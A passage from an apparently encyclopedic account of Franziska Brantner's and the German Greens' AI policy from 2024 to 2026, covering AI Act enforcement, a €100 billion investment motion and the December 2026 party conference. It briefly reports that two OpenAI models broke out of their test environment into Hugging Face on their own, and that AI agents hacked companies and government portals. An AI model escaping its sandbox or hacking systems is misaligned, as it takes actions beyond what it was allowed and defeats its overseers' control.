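Her two arguments are still in some tension. In November she treated uncertainty about foundation models as a reason to hold back binding rules, but by the time of the interview she was offering binding rules as a remedy for uncertainty. Companies may well prefer an imperfect rule to none, but the codes and standards setting out what they should do did not exist yet. On both occasions she was also defending what the government had agreed, so the change in her argument is better evidence that the government's position changed than that her convictions did.

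### How the rules stand in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year after the AI Act entered into force, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

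Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that firms building on other companies' models can now complain to the Commission if a developer's documentation, copyright policy or security falls short. The recruitment firm could do so if its supplier refused to provide the required information. An amending law postponed the firm's own duties as the provider of a high-risk system to 2 December 2027. The EU is therefore enforcing rules for models before most of its rules for high-risk applications apply, the reverse of the order the German government argued for in 2023.

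Germany has been slow to provide legal certainty. It missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities because the governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The Bundesregierung's implementing bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, dates from March 2026.

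An incident in July 2026 also weakened the German argument that a model's risks become real only in its applications. According to Gao, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. The danger apparently arose during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer had used the models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its new powers more actively.

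## Brantner on AI as Green co-leader, 2024 to 2026

Green delegates elected Brantner and Felix Banaszak as party leaders in November 2024, ten days after the governing coalition collapsed. She stayed at the Economy Ministry until May 2025, when the Christian Democrats and the SPD formed a new government and the Greens went into opposition. Brantner belongs to the party's pragmatic wing, the Realos, and Banaszak to its left wing. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen bei Wachstum und KI nicht auf der Bremse stehen* (2026), she tries to make the party attractive to business, and some left-wing Greens and much of the youth organisation find her too economically liberal.

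In opposition, Brantner no longer had to defend compromises with the FDP. But as co-leader she also spoke for her party, and other Greens did most of the detailed work on AI, above all Rebecca Lenhard, a member of the Bundestag. A Green text on AI therefore does not necessarily reflect Brantner's own views.

### Carrying out the AI Act

On 21 October 2025, Brantner was one of eleven named signatories of a Green group motion in the Bundestag, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025). They called the AI Act a pioneering legal framework and wanted Germany to implement it faster, promote innovation and strengthen digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to build, run and control key digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Germany was by then more than two months past the deadline for naming its supervisory authorities.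 Brantner's signature is good evidence that she still supported the law once she was free to criticise it.

The government's implementing bill had its first reading on 20 March 2026. Brantner spoke first for the Greens and Lenhard second, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented the bill, which leaves supervision largely with the authorities that already monitor each market. The Federal Network Agency would coordinate them, take complaints from the public and run a test environment for new applications. Wildberger said the government had deliberately avoided creating a new "super-authority" for AI.

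Wildberger also argued that safety was Europe's "moat", because trustworthiness would become a decisive advantage in health care, public administration and industry. By 2026 this argument no longer distinguished Brantner from the government. She had made much the same case in her 2024 interview, when she said she hoped "Made in Germany" would become a mark of quality for AI.

The minister was less content with the AI Act itself. He told the Bundestag that the government urgently wanted improvements at EU level and was taking an active part in talks on the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the law. One German aim that year was to move industrial AI out of the AI Act and into the laws for particular sectors. For example, the manufacturer of a machine that uses AI to stop when a worker's hand comes too close has to follow both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act's requirements for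 high-risk systems. Under the German plan, the machinery rules alone would cover the machine and its AI. That would spare the manufacturer some duplicate work, but the requirements for AI could then differ between sectors. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, criticised the plan.

Brantner's position on the government's wish to ease the rules for industrial AI is unclear, and her earlier arguments could support either side. In 2024 she had praised the AI Act for giving Europe one large market with common standards, which separate sector laws could weaken. But she had also said that Germany's best prospects were in industrial AI. Lagodinsky's criticism is not enough to infer her position, since she and the Green MEPs had already been on different sides in 2023.

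### The €100 billion proposal

In June 2026 the US government placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls, and foreign users lost access. *Grüne fordern 100 Milliarden Euro für KI-Investitionen* (2026), a news report of 1 July, described the Bundestag Green group's call for massive investment in European AI as a reaction to the cut-off. In the group's motion of 2 July, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues (2026) called the American decision a wake-up call and concluded that Europe must not depend entirely on individual foreign suppliers.

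They asked the German government to work for a strong competitiveness fund in the EU's next long-term budget, due to start in 2028, and to drop across-the-board cuts to the Commission's proposal. They wanted at least €100 billion to go to AI and the digital technologies and infrastructure it requires "in the coming years". Member states would pay most of this through their EU budget contributions, with Germany paying the most. They did not divide the sum between models, chips and data centres or give a final year, so it's hard to say how much would reach European model developers.

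Only the first of the motion's fifteen demands mentions the €100 billion. The rest give a better idea of what the group wanted to build:

- Federal, state and local authorities would act as an "anchor customer", a reliable early buyer, for trustworthy European and open-source AI, especially in critical infrastructure.
- The government would list the country's digital dependencies and set binding timetables for reducing the critical ones.
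- Small firms would receive vouchers for approved AI applications, on condition that they complete a short training module.
- Start-ups would get reserved time on publicly funded computers, and approval for real-world trials within four weeks.
- Europe would expand its research networks so that its companies could lead in the next generation of AI designs.

In March Wildberger had told the Bundestag about a Munich founder whose first customer was an American company, and he blamed Europe's slower and more complicated rules. The Greens thought such companies also lacked buyers at home, which is why they wanted the state to act as an anchor customer. A public contract gives a young firm income and a reference to show other customers. It also lets the state set conditions without passing a law, and the Greens wanted public buyers to insist on open standards, data protection and security. The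 risk is that authorities choose worse software because it is European.

Much of the motion's remedy does not match the event that prompted it. The Americans had cut off access to some of the most capable general-purpose models in the world. Lenhard and colleagues argued that Germany's success would not depend on ever larger models alone, and saw particular potential in smaller, specialised models for industry, trained on German companies' production data. Such models might serve an engineering firm very well, but they would not replace a leading general-purpose model for a software company that had built its products on one. The plans for computing capacity and research could eventually help to provide a replacement, but money alone won't guarantee a European supplier, as Aleph Alpha's retreat from foundation models shows.

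Brantner was not among the motion's 21 named signatories, who included Michael Kellner, a fellow parliamentary state secretary during her years at the Economy Ministry. Her absence does not indicate disagreement, since the signatories submitted the motion on behalf of the whole group. The motion's emphasis on industrial data is also close to what she said in 2024.

The motion was mainly about investment and contained little new on regulation. The group wanted Germany to apply the AI Act quickly, practicably and in a way that favoured innovation, with strong and independent supervisors. The motion's most concrete protections were for employees, who would have binding co-determination rights where AI directs their work, rates their performance or prepares personnel decisions. The group also referred to its earlier motion to clarify that Germany's equal treatment law covers automated decisions.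 A woman whom the recruitment tool had ranked too low would then have a clearer claim against the employer.

The Greens also set rules for their own use of AI that summer. In a resolution of 28 June, they decided to choose models according to transparent priorities and to keep up-to-date lists of approved and excluded suppliers. The resolution also treats open-source models as a possible security risk. The motion submitted four days later largely lacks this caution.

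### Safety rules for powerful models

By autumn 2026 the Greens were paying more attention to the dangers of the most capable systems. At their request, the Bundestag debated AI regulation on 25 September, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked the Greens for putting the subject on the agenda, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa. A version for the financial press, also headed *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), opened with calls from members of different groups for more safety and more European independence in AI.

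Brantner's name comes first among the keywords of another copy of the report, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), so she probably had a prominent part in the debate. The keyword order does not show which duties she wanted for developers. Even if she supported both safety and independence, that would reveal little about her view of binding rules for models, because so many groups favoured both goals.

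A month later, the Green group was more specific. The Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026) reported on 29 October that the group wanted stricter safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI systems. It also called on the government to strengthen the state's means of control and press for binding safety requirements. The group's motion is Bundestag paper 21/8810, "Strengthening AI safety – effectively limiting the risks of powerful AI systems". Hausding's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had scheduled half an hour for the first reading on 13 November.

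These demands contradict the 2023 joint paper on two central points. The Green group asked for binding requirements instead of the paper's codes, which initially carried no sanctions. It also wanted stricter rules for more powerful and autonomous systems, which is the reasoning behind the tiered approach that the three governments had rejected.

The Green group had already backed the Green MEPs' proposals on foundation models in November 2023, so this was not a change of mind. Since then, the AI Act has placed binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, so a call for binding rules in late 2026 means going beyond these duties or enforcing them more strictly.

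A German motion can also achieve only so much, because the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models and national authorities mostly deal with the applications built on them. Germany can build its own expertise and argue for stricter rules in Brussels, but it cannot set separate duties for OpenAI or Anthropic. The Bundestag is unlikely to adopt such a motion against the wishes of the governing majority, and even if it did, the motion would not legally bind the government.

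The motion is weaker evidence of Brantner's own position than the one she signed in October 2025. It shows that her parliamentary group, in a party she co-leads, now asks for more than her ministry would accept in 2023. In November 2023 she defended restraint because the field was still undefined, which is compatible with supporting stricter rules once the dangers are better known.

### The party conference in Berlin

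The Greens met in Berlin from 4 to 6 December 2026 and re-elected both leaders. Brantner, who ran unopposed, received about 80.3 per cent of the votes, and Banaszak, who had challengers, received 81.8 per cent. In her clearest known statement on AI as party leader, Brantner said in her speech that the party wanted to lead the debate on regulating AI and on promoting European AI models, the Pforzheimer-Zeitung reported. She named regulation and support for European developers together, whereas the governments' joint paper of 2023 had presented binding rules for models as a threat to European developers.

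Brantner put more effort into economic policy. She had largely shaped the leadership's main economic motion, "For the better. New growth for our country", which led to heated arguments. Critics who wanted to stress the limits that finite resources place on growth lost, but the youth organisation won a lower threshold for the party's planned tax on large fortunes.

Delegates spent most of the last day on AI and digitalisation, according to *Grüne setzen Parteitag fort* (2026). They debated a resolution titled "Artificial intelligence with people at the centre". Schachenmayr's *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03* sought to amend the November draft, which repeated the Bundestag group's call for at least €100 billion from the next EU budget and for the state to act as an anchor customer. The draft also contained some self-criticism: Europe had good reasons to treat digital change as a matter for regulation,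 but had invested "dramatically too little" in its own technology.

The draft's discussion of risks mentioned AI agents that had hacked companies and government portals, the spread of biological weapons, and some people's fear that AI could wipe out humanity within a few years. It also stated that nobody could seriously predict how the technology would develop. Under the draft, anyone who develops, offers or uses an AI system would be responsible for its risks. This principle is broader than Germany's 2023 position, which put most of the responsibility on those who apply a model, but it does not specify what a developer must do.

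Most of the known resistance concerned data centres. The draft already rejected fossil power generation at new data centres. Felix Schachenmayr, a party member from Berlin, wanted to halt all expansion of data centres that run on gas or other fossil fuels and to limit new data centres to 25 megawatts. He also wanted to ban biomass as a power source and raise the share of waste heat that operators must use from 20 to 60 per cent. Another amendment, Marxen's (2026) *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, would have deleted the statement that Europe needs more computing power and data centres, and given people's supply of drinking water and energy priority over new construction.

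Schachenmayr and Marxen were still collecting supporters for their amendments around 11 November, with 18 and 53 respectively. An amendment needed 91, at least 46 of them women. Their proposals may not have reached the floor in this form. Critics failed to add ecological conditions to the investment plan, Schulze (2026) reported in *Grünen-Parteitag debattiert über KI* for the newspaper taz. About a dozen activists had protested outside the hall early that morning against the €100 billion demand, with a banner reading "No AI at our expense!"

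Training the largest models takes data centres many times larger than the proposed limit of 25 megawatts, so the cap would have made it very difficult for Europe to develop its own alternative to the models the Americans had withheld. The smaller industrial models in the July motion could still have been developed under the cap. By refusing such conditions, the party kept open the option of a more ambitious and energy-intensive version of digital sovereignty.

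The party's delegates warned about the effects of data centres on the climate but did not want to slow AI development in Europe, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026). The article's headline singled out the state's role as a major customer. Younger speakers tended to stress the risks of AI, even though young people use it more.

The outcome suited Brantner, as the resolution's aims matched those in her speech. On AI, as on economic policy, delegates who wanted growth and investment defeated those who wanted stricter ecological limits. Her role in drafting the AI resolution is less clear than her role in the economic motion. The November draft described itself as only the beginning of the party's debate and instructed the executive board, which she and Banaszak lead, to make AI a priority for 2027.
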